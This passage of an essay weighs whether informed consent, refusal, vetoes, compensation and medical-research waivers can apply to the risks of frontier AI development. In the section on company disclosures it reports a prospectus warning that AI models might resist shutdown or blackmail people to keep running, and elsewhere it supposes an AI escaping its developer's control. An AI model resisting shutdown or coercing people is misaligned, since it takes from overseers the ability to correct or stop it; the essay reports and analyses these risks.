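Yampolskiy asked Fridman to imagine an inventor who presents the first car and announces that cars will kill 100,000 Americans a year. Yampolskiy doubted that people would allow cars. Fridman replied that the real figure is 30,000 to 40,000, and that most people would probably accept that many deaths in return for the benefits.

Neither figure would have been available when cars were new, and nobody in 1900 could have foreseen how many people cars would kill or how completely they would change cities. If people can consent only to a technology whose effects they can predict, nobody could have consented to the car. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Yampolskiy himself used Facebook as an example of how unpredictable technology is. He said it began as a way to meet women on campus and ended up destroying democracy. The claim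 about democracy is an exaggeration, but hardly anyone using Facebook in 2004 expected it to influence elections.

He could restrict his argument to technologies whose worst effects nobody could reverse. He told Fridman that someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and move on, but that humanity gets only one chance with an existential risk. In The Great Simplification, he gives a general rule against creating anything its creators can't control or that could kill many people. This would exempt the car and Facebook.

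But it would also change the argument against superintelligence, which would then be that the technology might kill everyone and nobody could undo the mistake. That objection would remain even if everyone understood the danger perfectly. Lack of understanding would make things worse, because people would be less able to judge whether the danger was worth accepting, but it wouldn't be the main reason to stop.

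### Refusing without understanding

Yampolskiy thinks people understand too little about superintelligence to agree to it, but he is happy for them to oppose it. In The Great Simplification, he welcomes local campaigns against data centres, although he says the campaigners' reasons are completely different from his and may be mistaken.

Requiring people to be informed when they consent but not when they refuse can look like a double standard, because information matters for refusals too. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a doctor could be liable for failing to explain the risks of refusing a test for cervical cancer. His patient, Rena Truman, had declined the test several times and later died of the disease.

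A doctor can't test a patient without permission, however little the patient understands, and must respect even a badly informed refusal. But agreement that is just as badly informed may not count as permission. If consent waives a prohibition, as Manson and O'Neill hold, the prohibition stays in place when someone doesn't understand enough to waive it. Yampolskiy can therefore require more understanding from people who agree than from people who refuse.

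That doesn't make refusal safe. If a superintelligence is as unpredictable as Yampolskiy thinks, people who refuse it don't know what they are giving up. Truman's refusal mainly endangered herself, but a public refusal of advanced AI might delay a cure for someone who would gladly have taken the risk. Yampolskiy replies that narrow systems could deliver the cures. If so, people would give up much less by refusing superintelligence, but nobody knows how much narrow systems can do.

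### What companies tell people

If informed consent is possible, it requires that people have the information that exists. AI companies publish a good deal of it, but mostly for readers who are not being asked to consent.

| Document | Main readers | What it tells them | Choice it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests | Researchers, officials and journalists | Known dangers and test results | None over whether the company releases the model |
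| Terms of service | Users | Rules of use, limits on what the company owes them | Accept them or don't use the product |
| Share prospectus | Investors | Dangers to the business, including harm its products might do | Buy the shares or don't |

In The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy complains that every report on a new model says the model failed all its tests, and that the company releases it anyway. He exaggerates, since these reports, called system cards, also describe many tests that models pass. But he is right that publishing an alarming result doesn't give the public any say over the release. System cards also usually come out with the model, too late to warn outsiders about its training and internal testing.

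Terms of service reach more people but contain less information about the dangers. OpenAI's December 2024 terms warned users that answers might be wrong and generally limited the company's liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. A research consent form with a similar limit would probably violate the Common Rule's ban on asking subjects to give up legal rights.

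In a 2018 study of how people read such terms, the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms said the company would share users' data with employers and the National Security Agency, and that users would pay with their first-born child. Almost all the students who joined missed these clauses.

Anthropic has given investors a much fuller warning. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company says in its 335-page prospectus that models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to keep themselves running. It also says that if it uses its models to build their successors, the older models could pass on flaws that are hard to find, and new models might be developed too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s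 IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes another warning that people could use AI to design biological weapons.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The difference in length doesn't prove that Anthropic's products are more dangerous. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. They have good reason to, because investors can sue over risks a company left out.

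Investors also saw the warnings before the public did. Anthropic submitted a draft to the regulator confidentially in June 2026. By 30 September, a 261-page version was circulating among investors, and journalists had seen it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The public filing followed in late October. This is a normal way to list a company, but it shows that the document is meant for investors. One investment analyst told the newspaper that the more immediate issue was how misbehaving models would affect Anthropic's ability to grow.

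Anyone can now read the prospectus, and companies publish some warnings for the public. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. People who look for this information can learn a lot about the danger.

### Estimates that differ by a factor of 200

A person deciding whether to accept a catastrophic risk would want to know how large it is. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the odds of extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Semafor's business writers were wondering at the time how lawyers would word such a danger in a prospectus. The next month, Anthropic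 wrote that its technology "could" pose existential risks, which would be true whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

Other estimates are much lower. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, rejects the alarm more fundamentally. In a post that Fridman read to Yampolskiy, LeCun argued that people control the risks of AI because they build it and decide what it becomes.

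The estimates cover different periods and events. Hinton's covers thirty years and the superforecasters' almost eighty. Yampolskiy's figure of more than 99% assumes somebody builds a superintelligence. The median in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%, but the question covered permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction. Even allowing for these differences, Yampolskiy's estimate is more than 200 times the superforecasters', and no experiment can safely show which is right.

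This disagreement makes consent harder but doesn't rule it out. Doctors sometimes disagree about a treatment, and an honest doctor tells the patient so. An AI company could likewise publish the range of estimates, explain why they differ and say which it believes. Anyone who then accepted the risk would know that the experts might be badly wrong.

A review board would want a very good reason to expose healthy volunteers to even a 0.38% risk of death. At that rate, about 42 of the 11,028 people in Emanuel's review would have died, and none did. The comparison is rough, because the superforecasters were guessing about the rest of the century, while Emanuel counted results from trials lasting days or weeks.

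### What people understand

Surveys suggest that many people don't recognise or understand the AI they already use. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center gave 11,004 US adults six everyday examples of technology and asked which used AI. Only 30% answered all six correctly. In an August 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% thought ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database. Chatbots generate their answers by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, though they may also search the web.

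These mistakes matter more for some decisions than for others. A person who thinks a chatbot is quoting from a database may trust it too much when it invents a medical fact, but she can still understand that an AI system might escape its developer's control. The two surveys didn't test understanding of that danger, so they can't show how many people are informed enough to accept or reject it.

Some medical researchers check that volunteers understand a study by asking them to explain it in their own words before they sign, then going over anything they got wrong. An AI company could do this with adults who offer to test a new companion chatbot. It couldn't tell them everything the chatbot might do, but most adults can understand a plain warning that nobody yet knows how months of daily use will affect them.

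## Whether everyone exposed could consent, refuse or withdraw

People can avoid the risk of nanoparticles in sunscreen by buying one without them, but someone who lives beside a nuclear power station can't decline the risk of a meltdown while the neighbours accept it. Van de Poel calls the sunscreen risk largely individual and the meltdown risk collective, and gives this difference as one reason medicine's consent rules fit technology badly. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, also counts scale among the most prominent differences between the two fields, since medical practice typically involves only one patient.

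People can avoid only some of the risks of frontier AI by refusing to use it. An adult who fears that a companion chatbot would make them lonelier can choose not to use one. But if an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed everyone, the dead would include people who had refused to use it. Hugging Face's situation fell between these two cases. It could have lowered its risk of a break-in with better security, or removed the risk by going offline and closing its business, but it could not decline OpenAI's test.

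If even one person refuses a collective risk, the developer has to stop for everybody's sake or expose that person anyway.

### A veto for everyone

Requiring a patient's consent gives the patient a veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lets a single non-expert block a procedure against the will of many expert physicians. The veto rarely burdens anyone else much, because it covers only what happens to the patient.

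In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) asks what would happen if nobody could impose a risk on others without their actual consent. Any resident of a town could stop everyone else from driving there. The drivers could stop that resident from heating a house with coal, because the fumes endanger their health. People would block each other, creating "a society of stalemates".

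Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) contrasts two standards for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Conventional risk analysis compares everyone's combined benefits with everyone's combined risks. The ethics of clinical trials is stricter and compares each person's risks with their own benefits. Hansson thinks these standards grew out of tradition more than argument. A developer who cites the total value of future cures is using the looser standard. Neither standard requires the developer to get anyone's consent, so critics who demand it are asking for more.

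Unanimous consent would be unlikely even if refusals were very rare. If a developer asked all 8 billion people for permission, and each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, eight people would refuse on average. The chance that nobody refused would be (1 − 1/1,000,000,000) raised to the power of 8 billion, which is almost exactly e^−8, or about 0.03%. For a 50% chance of unanimous consent, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. Even in a town of 10,000, if each resident independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing, the chance of unanimous consent would be less than 0.005%.

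Real people influence each other, so their refusals would cluster instead of being independent. This could make unanimity more likely, but it wouldn't help much if refusal was common. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, cites a YouGov poll of the UK electorate in which 74% said the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". The poll is three years old, and a group that campaigns against such AI commissioned it. Even if it greatly overstates the opposition, refusal is far more common than one in a billion.

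The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, draws a dilemma from Hansson's work. If everyone has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people. If they don't, Hansson says nobody should call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström thinks what the leading AI companies are doing is morally impermissible, but he concludes that individual informed consent is the wrong standard for judging it and calls for democratic consent instead.

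A critic could accept the veto and say that a technology this dangerous should be blocked. But the veto would also block any other project that puts everyone at some risk, however small the risk or large the benefit. Hansson also objects that asking for consent gives the public a finished proposal to accept or reject, when people should be helping to develop the alternatives.

The veto argument is most persuasive when one stubborn person could block everyone else. It shows that a developer can't be expected to satisfy all 8 billion people, but not that a developer may ignore several billion of them, which is closer to the actual situation if the polls are even roughly right.

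### People who cannot answer

Even if nobody objected, a developer couldn't get everyone's consent, because many people are unable to give it. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents can decide for young children, but American rules limit the research they can permit. If a study offers a healthy child no benefit, its risk normally can't exceed that of daily life. The rules allow more risk when the child may benefit directly, and a developer would say children will benefit from AI. But the likely benefit has to justify the risk and compare well with the alternatives, and people disagree about whether AI meets those conditions. Some adults, such as people with advanced dementia, can't consent either, and competent adults in a dictatorship may not be free to give or refuse consent.

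Consent is harder to apply to future people. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong discusses deliberate changes to the climate, which would affect people for generations. He points out that nobody could comply with a rule requiring explicit consent from everyone affected, because that would include people who don't exist yet. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that descendants would inherit.

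Future people can't consent to frontier AI, but they also can't consent to growing up without it, or to the roads and debts they will inherit. Their lack of consent is therefore no special objection to AI. There are still limits on how people alive today may treat them. A company that buries leaking waste where someone will build a school in 2100 does wrong because the waste will make the children ill, whether or not they could have consented.

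Extinction adds a further puzzle, because it would prevent most future people from existing, and it is doubtful that anyone can wrong a person who never exists. Häggström mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, which would make even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equivalent to 10 billion deaths. But he has come to see such arguments as an impractical detour, since AI might kill people who are alive now. The charge that AI developers are experimenting on humanity can likewise be limited to the 8 billion people alive now, which avoids the puzzle.

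### Use, representatives and payment

If nobody can collect 8 billion signatures, tacit consent might take their place. People give it through their behaviour instead of saying yes, so using ChatGPT might count as accepting the risks of AI. But even if 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, that is only about 15% of humanity. Adding the users of other chatbots would raise the share by less than their numbers suggest, because many of them also use ChatGPT. Some 2 billion people have no internet connection. And however many users consented, they couldn't consent for other people.

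A subtler version infers consent from the risks people accept elsewhere. Most people travel by car, so perhaps they would accept a similar level of risk from AI. Wong objects that this requires an objective way to tell when two risks are similar. It also assumes that people apply the same values to shopping as to other decisions, and that these values don't change. If all this were true, experts could work out what people had agreed to without asking them. But experts' estimates of the risk from frontier AI are too far apart to establish whether it is similar to a risk people already accept.

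Martin and Schinzinger suggested proxy consent by a group representing people of "like interests, concerns, and exposure to risk". Van de Poel notes that they don't say whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, the veto problem returns on a smaller scale. In a group of 100 people who each have a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all agree is about 0.003%. In a group of twelve it is 28%, but twelve people can hardly represent the world. If a majority is enough, the people it outvotes haven't consented. Van de Poel thinks a majority decision may still be a good way to respect people's autonomy, but doubts that it is informed consent.

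The group would also have to agree on how to treat risk. Hansson notes that philosophers have found no single rule that everyone would follow when choosing under uncertainty. Two representatives could disagree even if both represented their constituents faithfully. One who focuses on the worst outcome would reject any real chance of extinction, while one who weighs each outcome by its probability might accept a small chance in return for very large benefits.

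Giving a few parties a veto over AI development would be more workable than giving one to each of 8 billion people. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses computer chips that would enforce agreed rules on AI development. Under some designs, any party whose approval the rules required could in effect stop the whole industry. The paper suggests that this might be an advantage, because AI development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders. But it also predicts that major states would reject an arrangement that could shut them out of frontier AI research indefinitely. A government's approval also doesn't necessarily mean that its citizens have consented.

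The third substitute is compensation. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents an economic model in which a household can veto AI development. A veto permanently costs the household a fixed share of its consumption, because stopping AI would take intense government intervention. Development is efficient in this model if the winners could in principle compensate the losers. A household that strongly dislikes risk will veto even efficient development if it can't insure itself against losing out, but will accept it with full insurance. So some people who would refuse AI today might agree if they were sure of a share in the gains.

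But the model calculates those gains on the assumption that humanity survives. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. A developer could try to pay people in advance instead. American regulators have commonly valued preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, each person exposed to a 1% risk of death should get $100,000. Paying everyone would cost $800 trillion, more than six times what the world produces in a year. The usual method would value lives in poor countries less, because people there can afford to spend less on avoiding danger. Even a generous payment wouldn't amount to consent, since nobody could escape the risk by returning the money.

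### Who can withdraw

Chatbot users can withdraw in much the same way as volunteers in a drug trial. In both cases, withdrawal prevents further exposure. Closing an account doesn't undo the effect of past conversations or remove what a model has already learned from them, just as leaving a trial doesn't undo doses already taken. People who depend on the product, such as an employee whose manager requires it, can't withdraw as freely.

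Bystanders can't use a right to withdraw if they don't know about the test. The software maintainer who dealt with the UK AI Security Institute's agent could have ignored its messages, but couldn't have withdrawn from the test without knowing that the messages were part of one. Nobody at Hugging Face knew during the attack that it came from a test.

A person who knows all about a catastrophic risk still can't escape it. They could withdraw only by making the developers stop, so a right to withdraw would be another veto, one that never expires. Suppose everyone on Earth had agreed, and each person then had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of changing their mind. The first withdrawal would come, on average, after about six and a half weeks.

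Some critics of geoengineering make a similar complaint about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. They call it inherently undemocratic because people couldn't opt out or directly control it once it had begun. Wong replies that people might consent in another way, for instance through institutions they accept. He thinks the demand for a direct say depends on an ideal of democracy that not everyone shares.

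Wong's reply works better for starting a project than for ending one. People who consent through an institution can withdraw through it only if it has the power to stop what it permitted. A government loses that power once a company has published a dangerous model's weights, so even people acting together can no longer withdraw.

### Driving, flying and the rising bridge

If an AI developer needs everyone's consent to put them at risk, so do drivers and airlines. Aeroplanes occasionally crash into houses, and nobody asks the people who live under a flight path for permission. A critic who would allow flying but not frontier AI has to explain why only AI requires everyone's consent.

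The obvious difference is the size of the risk. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, most people would condemn driving with a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian but accept a one-in-a-billion chance. Nobody has found a convincing way to derive the limit between acceptable and unacceptable risks. The American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could provide one. He argued that if stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, it is odd to say that a small enough chance of killing them doesn't. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, is more optimistic that a rights-based ethics can solve the problem.

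A better way to distinguish the risks is to ask whether bad luck averages out over many cases. Hansson compares a region that would have 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones. With so many accidents, a government that requires seat belts can be confident of saving about 100 lives a year. It can also learn from each crash and change the rules. Hansson says this reasoning fails for extreme events such as nuclear war, even if people make many other decisions in the same way. Human extinction is the clearest case, because nobody would be left to benefit from better luck or learn from the mistake.

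Hansson also explains why driving is acceptable without everyone's consent. He starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that stronger considerations can override it. If any greater benefit to anyone could override this right, a factory could poison its neighbours for the sake of distant customers. But nobody could drive if only a benefit to the person at risk could override it, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey. She may still gain from a system that lets her drive too, or from one in which she accepts fumes from a local factory while people elsewhere accept fumes from factories that make things she uses. Hansson concludes that people should face a risk only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

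Driving roughly meets this standard in a country with decent traffic laws. Frontier AI doesn't clearly meet it, because the founders of AI companies may gain far more than most of the people they put at risk, and nobody has guaranteed the rest a fair share. Hansson described a similar unfairness in an earlier talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000). Mainstream economics doesn't endorse taking goods from rich people without their agreement, but risk analysis allows the rich to put a poor person in danger against her will if they benefit enough. A critic can use Hansson's standard to condemn frontier AI while allowing cars. But that objection is about unfairness, so making the system fairer could resolve it without everyone's consent.

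In a paper written in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compares Altman to a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a bridge that has begun to lift. In the example, you are riding with two close relatives. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would refuse. Häggström notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new AI model, that far more is at stake, and that the driver, unlike Altman, at least asks. He thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back.

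The example works well against a driver who jumps without asking, but it makes asking look easier than it is. Three passengers can answer in seconds, and if one says no, everyone only arrives five minutes late. Among 8 billion passengers, somebody would refuse even a very safe manoeuvre.

The example also depends on how little the passengers would gain. Suppose one of your relatives is having a heart attack and will die unless the taxi crosses now. Jumping would expose four people to a 1% risk of death, or 0.04 expected deaths, to save one life. Many people would tell the driver to jump. Someone with a fatal disease may see frontier AI this way. Häggström accepts that AI could do a lot of good, but he thinks the possible loss is many orders of magnitude greater. Even so, whether the risk is worth taking depends on the probability of disaster, which is known in the taxi example but not for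 AI.

Häggström thinks the uncertainty is a reason for developers to hold back until they have shown that the risk is small. The uncertainty could also mean that the true risk is far below 1%. Humanity survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but that proves little about the risk, since even the taxi driver would succeed 99 times in 100.

Häggström discusses how much risk would be acceptable using the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continuing to develop AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals 8,000 expected deaths, though he hesitates to rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also warns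 against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

People have taken a risk like this before. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, and the test went ahead in July 1945. In their report, dated the following year, they still called further work "highly desirable". Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. The project was secret, so the public couldn't have objected. Someone can think the physicists should have waited for more certainty without thinking they needed the consent of everyone on Earth.

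### The losses from stopping

Halting AI would also affect people without their consent. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If frontier AI would have led to a way of ending the disease, and a halt delayed that by ten years, about six million more people would die of it.

Requiring everyone's consent can't settle whether AI development should continue or stop, because somebody would refuse each option. As Hansson says, actual consent helps little when every option carries a risk. A critic who would let one person's refusal stop AI development, but not prevent a halt, is treating a world without further development as the default and needs to justify that choice.

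The usual argument is that exposing someone to danger is worse than failing to help them. If consent waives a claim, withholding a cure from patients wrongs them in the same way only if they have a claim to it. A chemist would wrong her neighbours by continuing an experiment that might blow up their houses. She would wrong nobody by retiring the year before she would have discovered a drug, even though people die for lack of it, and an AI company that stops work is in the same position.

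A government that forces every company to stop is harder to defend, because it prevents people from getting help that someone else wants to give them. The Abigail Alliance, named after a young woman who had died of cancer, made a similar complaint about medicines. It argued that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to drugs that have passed only the first stage of testing. A US federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2007, but Congress gave some of these patients another route to unapproved drugs in 2018, so their complaint was serious even though they lacked the right they claimed. Unlike them, a patient who demands faster AI development is asking for a risk to everyone's life, not just their own.

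One of Hansson's examples seems to support the patients. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the manager must release the gas over 10,000 people, each of whom will have a 0.1% chance of dying, so about ten people will probably die. Hansson thinks a rational manager could decide not to send the repairman, because sacrificing him would be unfair. By the same reasoning, perhaps everyone should accept a small risk from AI to save people who will otherwise almost certainly die. But the manager would be sending the repairman to his probable death, whereas a government that halts AI would not have caused the patients' cancer.

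This makes withholding a cure a lesser wrong than exposing people to extinction, but someone the cure would have saved still has a complaint. Switching off existing models would need a stronger justification than halting new frontier models, because it would take away something people already rely on, such as a blind person's description of the street ahead, rather than deny them something they have never had.

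Counting lives doesn't clearly favour continuing. If a ten-year delay caused six million deaths, that would equal the expected deaths from a 0.075% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Anyone who thinks the added risk of extinction is higher than that would have to favour the delay, if these were the only two effects. But both figures are guesses, since frontier AI might do nothing about malaria.

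Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the requirement of consent to solar geoengineering isn't absolute when the climate is getting worse and governments are slow to act. A similar argument for frontier AI would have to show that going without it is also an emergency. Häggström reports that Aaronson defends his 2% partly in this way, because so much else threatens to destroy humanity and AI might prevent it. If Aaronson is right, stopping AI development would both withhold a benefit and leave everyone exposed to other dangers they haven't agreed to. Critics of AI would then have to show that those dangers are smaller than the danger from AI.

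## How research proceeds without each person's consent

A city that fluoridates its tap water to study tooth decay can't leave out the residents who object, so it could never do the study if it needed everyone's consent. Regulators have therefore written rules that let researchers study people who haven't individually agreed, mainly when the risk is very low, when patients are unconscious and close to death, or when an experiment affects a whole group at once. If frontier AI met the conditions of one of these exceptions, its developers could argue that even medical researchers don't always need consent.

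### Waivers for low-risk studies

An ethics review board can grant a waiver of consent, which is formal permission to do research without the subjects' consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the board must find and document that the study meets five conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
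3. If they use private information or biological samples that identify people, they could not practicably do the research without the identifying details.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional relevant information afterwards.

Minimal risk means the likely harm is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine medical and psychological exams. Suppose researchers want to compare infection rates in the records of 50,000 former hospital patients. Many of the patients have moved or died, and the main danger is a data leak, so a board would probably grant a waiver if the researchers kept the records secure. The rights in the fourth condition can't include the right to consent, because every waiver would then violate that condition.

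The 2016 health research guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) also require the study to have important social value. Under them, boards should first look for a way to keep part of the consent process, such as telling people what a study is for without describing every procedure. A later American rule, *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent for Minimal Risk Clinical Investigations* (2023), covers waivers for low-risk trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

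Some research on chatbot users could meet these conditions, such as OpenAI's search of three million conversations for signs of emotional attachment. A study like that might not need a waiver. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) allows researchers to reuse existing information without consent if they record it so that nobody can readily identify the people, don't contact them and don't try to re-identify them. It also allows them to reuse identifiable information that is publicly available. So even if Congress extended the Common Rule to AI companies, much of their research on public posts would not require consent.

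The Zurich experiment on Reddit would have had more trouble meeting the rules for research without consent. American rules exempt some brief, harmless behavioural experiments, but if they involve deception, each person must agree beforehand to being misled. Without that agreement, the Zurich team would have needed a waiver. The CIOMS guidelines allow deception only if the researchers haven't withheld anything that would lead a reasonable person to refuse. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and many of its members would have refused if they had known AI was being used.

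OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GPT-4o fails a different condition for waiving consent, which is that asking for it must be impracticable. The company may reasonably have expected the risk to be minimal, but it could have asked for volunteers. When AI development risks catastrophe, asking everyone is clearly impracticable, and the question is whether the risk is minimal.

The answer depends on whose estimate is right. The superforecasters' median estimate is a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI before 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 per year. An American's chance of dying in a road accident is about 1 in 8,500 per year. If the superforecasters are right, AI is less likely than traffic to kill an American, and traffic is an everyday risk. The AI experts' estimate of 3% implies an annual risk of about 1 in 2,600, roughly three times that of traffic. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% within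 thirty years implies an annual risk at least 28 times that of traffic.

A developer can therefore argue that the risk is minimal, but a board could grant a waiver only if it found that the risk is minimal, and nobody can show that while the estimates differ so widely. Comparing AI's risks with those of daily life also creates a loophole, because each new model would look less risky if AI companies made daily life more dangerous. Many ethicists avoid this by using the daily life of healthy people in safe surroundings as the standard.

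American boards can also waive consent for studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve. The risk doesn't have to be minimal; researchers only have to show that they couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver. A state that wanted to compare two AI systems for processing welfare claims might qualify, even though a wrong decision could leave a family without money for food. The likely justification is that officials already decide how these programmes work and answer to voters for the results. A company that releases a chatbot to the world has no such authority and doesn't answer to voters.

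Researchers sometimes ask people for broad consent to store their information and use it in future studies. If someone refuses, a board can't later grant either kind of waiver for those uses. A developer under the same rule couldn't ask users whether it may keep their conversations for research and then get a waiver for those who refused.

### Emergency research

A doctor who enrols an unconscious patient in a study of blood loss can't use the general waiver, because the study is much riskier than daily life. Since 1996 the FDA has allowed such studies under a separate rule, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR). The rule applies only when patients are in a life-threatening situation and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The patients' condition must also leave them unable to consent, the treatment must be too urgent to wait until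 someone can reach a legal representative, and the researchers must have no reasonable way to identify the patients in advance. Taking part must offer each patient the prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies, and the risks must be reasonable.

Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place. They must publicly announce the plans, risks and expected benefits before the study starts, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. If the researchers can't find a patient's legal representative in time, they must try to reach a relative who can object. They must tell patients who recover about the study as soon as possible, and those patients may leave it.

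If a board rejects a study under this rule, the company sponsoring it must promptly tell the FDA and any other board considering a similar study. This makes it harder for the company to keep applying to boards until one approves.

Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for its researchers, says these requirements mean that "in essence the community 'consents'". This overstates the community's role, because the FDA requires only consultation, and a community's representatives can object without stopping the study. The CIOMS guidelines are stricter and forbid emergency research that lacks substantial support in the community. Even consultation can be difficult. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* reports that most comments on the draft rule supported consultation and public disclosure, but some people thought the requirements would be impossible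 to meet.

Northfield Laboratories used the exception between 2003 and 2006 to test a blood substitute called PolyHeme in a study of about 700 badly injured patients. People could refuse to take part by wearing a special wristband, without stopping the study for everyone else, but only if they had heard about this option before they were injured. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA never approved the product.

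A developer might argue that humanity is in an emergency too, since people are dying of diseases that AI could help cure and a less careful rival might build a dangerous system first. A patient with untreatable cancer is in a life-threatening situation and might benefit directly from faster progress. But most people are neither dying nor unconscious. Developers can't ask them all because there are too many of them, and the FDA doesn't accept that reason. No one has evidence, comparable to an animal trial, that a more capable AI system would benefit each person it endangers.

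The FDA's exception is also meant for decisions that doctors must make within minutes or hours. Companies spend months or years planning a new frontier model, so they have time to tell the public what they intend to build and to hear objections. Sen and colleagues, who studied the ethics of deliberately exposing people to risk, write that public engagement should be proportional to the risk. By that standard, a company that thinks its work might cause human extinction needs to engage the public far more than one testing a blood substitute.

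### Trials on whole villages and hospitals

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups of people, such as villages, schools or hospital wards, to one treatment or another. They do this when a treatment can only be delivered to a whole group, such as a radio campaign against smoking, or when people in the same group would influence each other. *Ethical and policy issues in cluster randomized trials* includes among its research questions what researchers should do if everyone in a group will be affected and one person refuses.

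Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) set out fifteen recommendations in *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*. They say that researchers still need consent unless an ethics board waives it, and that a board may do so only if the study isn't feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. They also warn researchers not to choose a cluster trial just to avoid asking for consent. If a board waives consent for the treatment, researchers may still need it to collect data, since a resident who can't avoid fluoridated water, for example, can still refuse a dental examination.

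They also count someone as a research subject only if researchers intend to treat them, directly target them by changing their surroundings, interact with them to collect data about them, or obtain private information that identifies them. If a trial teaches doctors to follow the latest evidence, the doctors are subjects but their patients usually aren't.

It can be hard to decide when a study needs consent. In 2014 and 2015, a group led by the surgeon Karl Bilimoria randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to keep the usual limits on trainees' working hours or to allow longer shifts. Neither the trainees nor the patients gave consent. Patients did about equally well in both groups, but the advocacy group Public Citizen complained that the researchers should have asked for consent. The trial changed only the trainees' schedules, but patients would have suffered if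 tired surgeons had made more mistakes.

Under these criteria, people in a randomised test of a chatbot are research subjects. Someone who has never used AI isn't a subject, even if AI might kill them, because the developer isn't treating them, targeting them or collecting data about them. This is a serious problem for critics who say that AI companies have made everyone on Earth a subject of an experiment. They can reply that people who live near a laboratory aren't its subjects either, but still have a right not to be poisoned by it.

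Weijer and colleagues also consider people outside a study, and point out that a trial can pose a small risk to each individual but a significant one to the group. Extinction is the most extreme example of a group risk. Even if the superforecasters are right and AI is less likely than traffic to kill any one person, AI could kill everyone at once, which traffic can't.

### Who can give permission for a group

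Before starting a cluster trial, researchers often seek permission from a gatekeeper, such as a head teacher, a mayor or a village chief. Weijer and colleagues say that gatekeepers shouldn't consent on anyone's behalf. A relative who decides for an unconscious patient usually knows what the patient would want, but a mayor doesn't know this about each resident, and most residents can answer for themselves.

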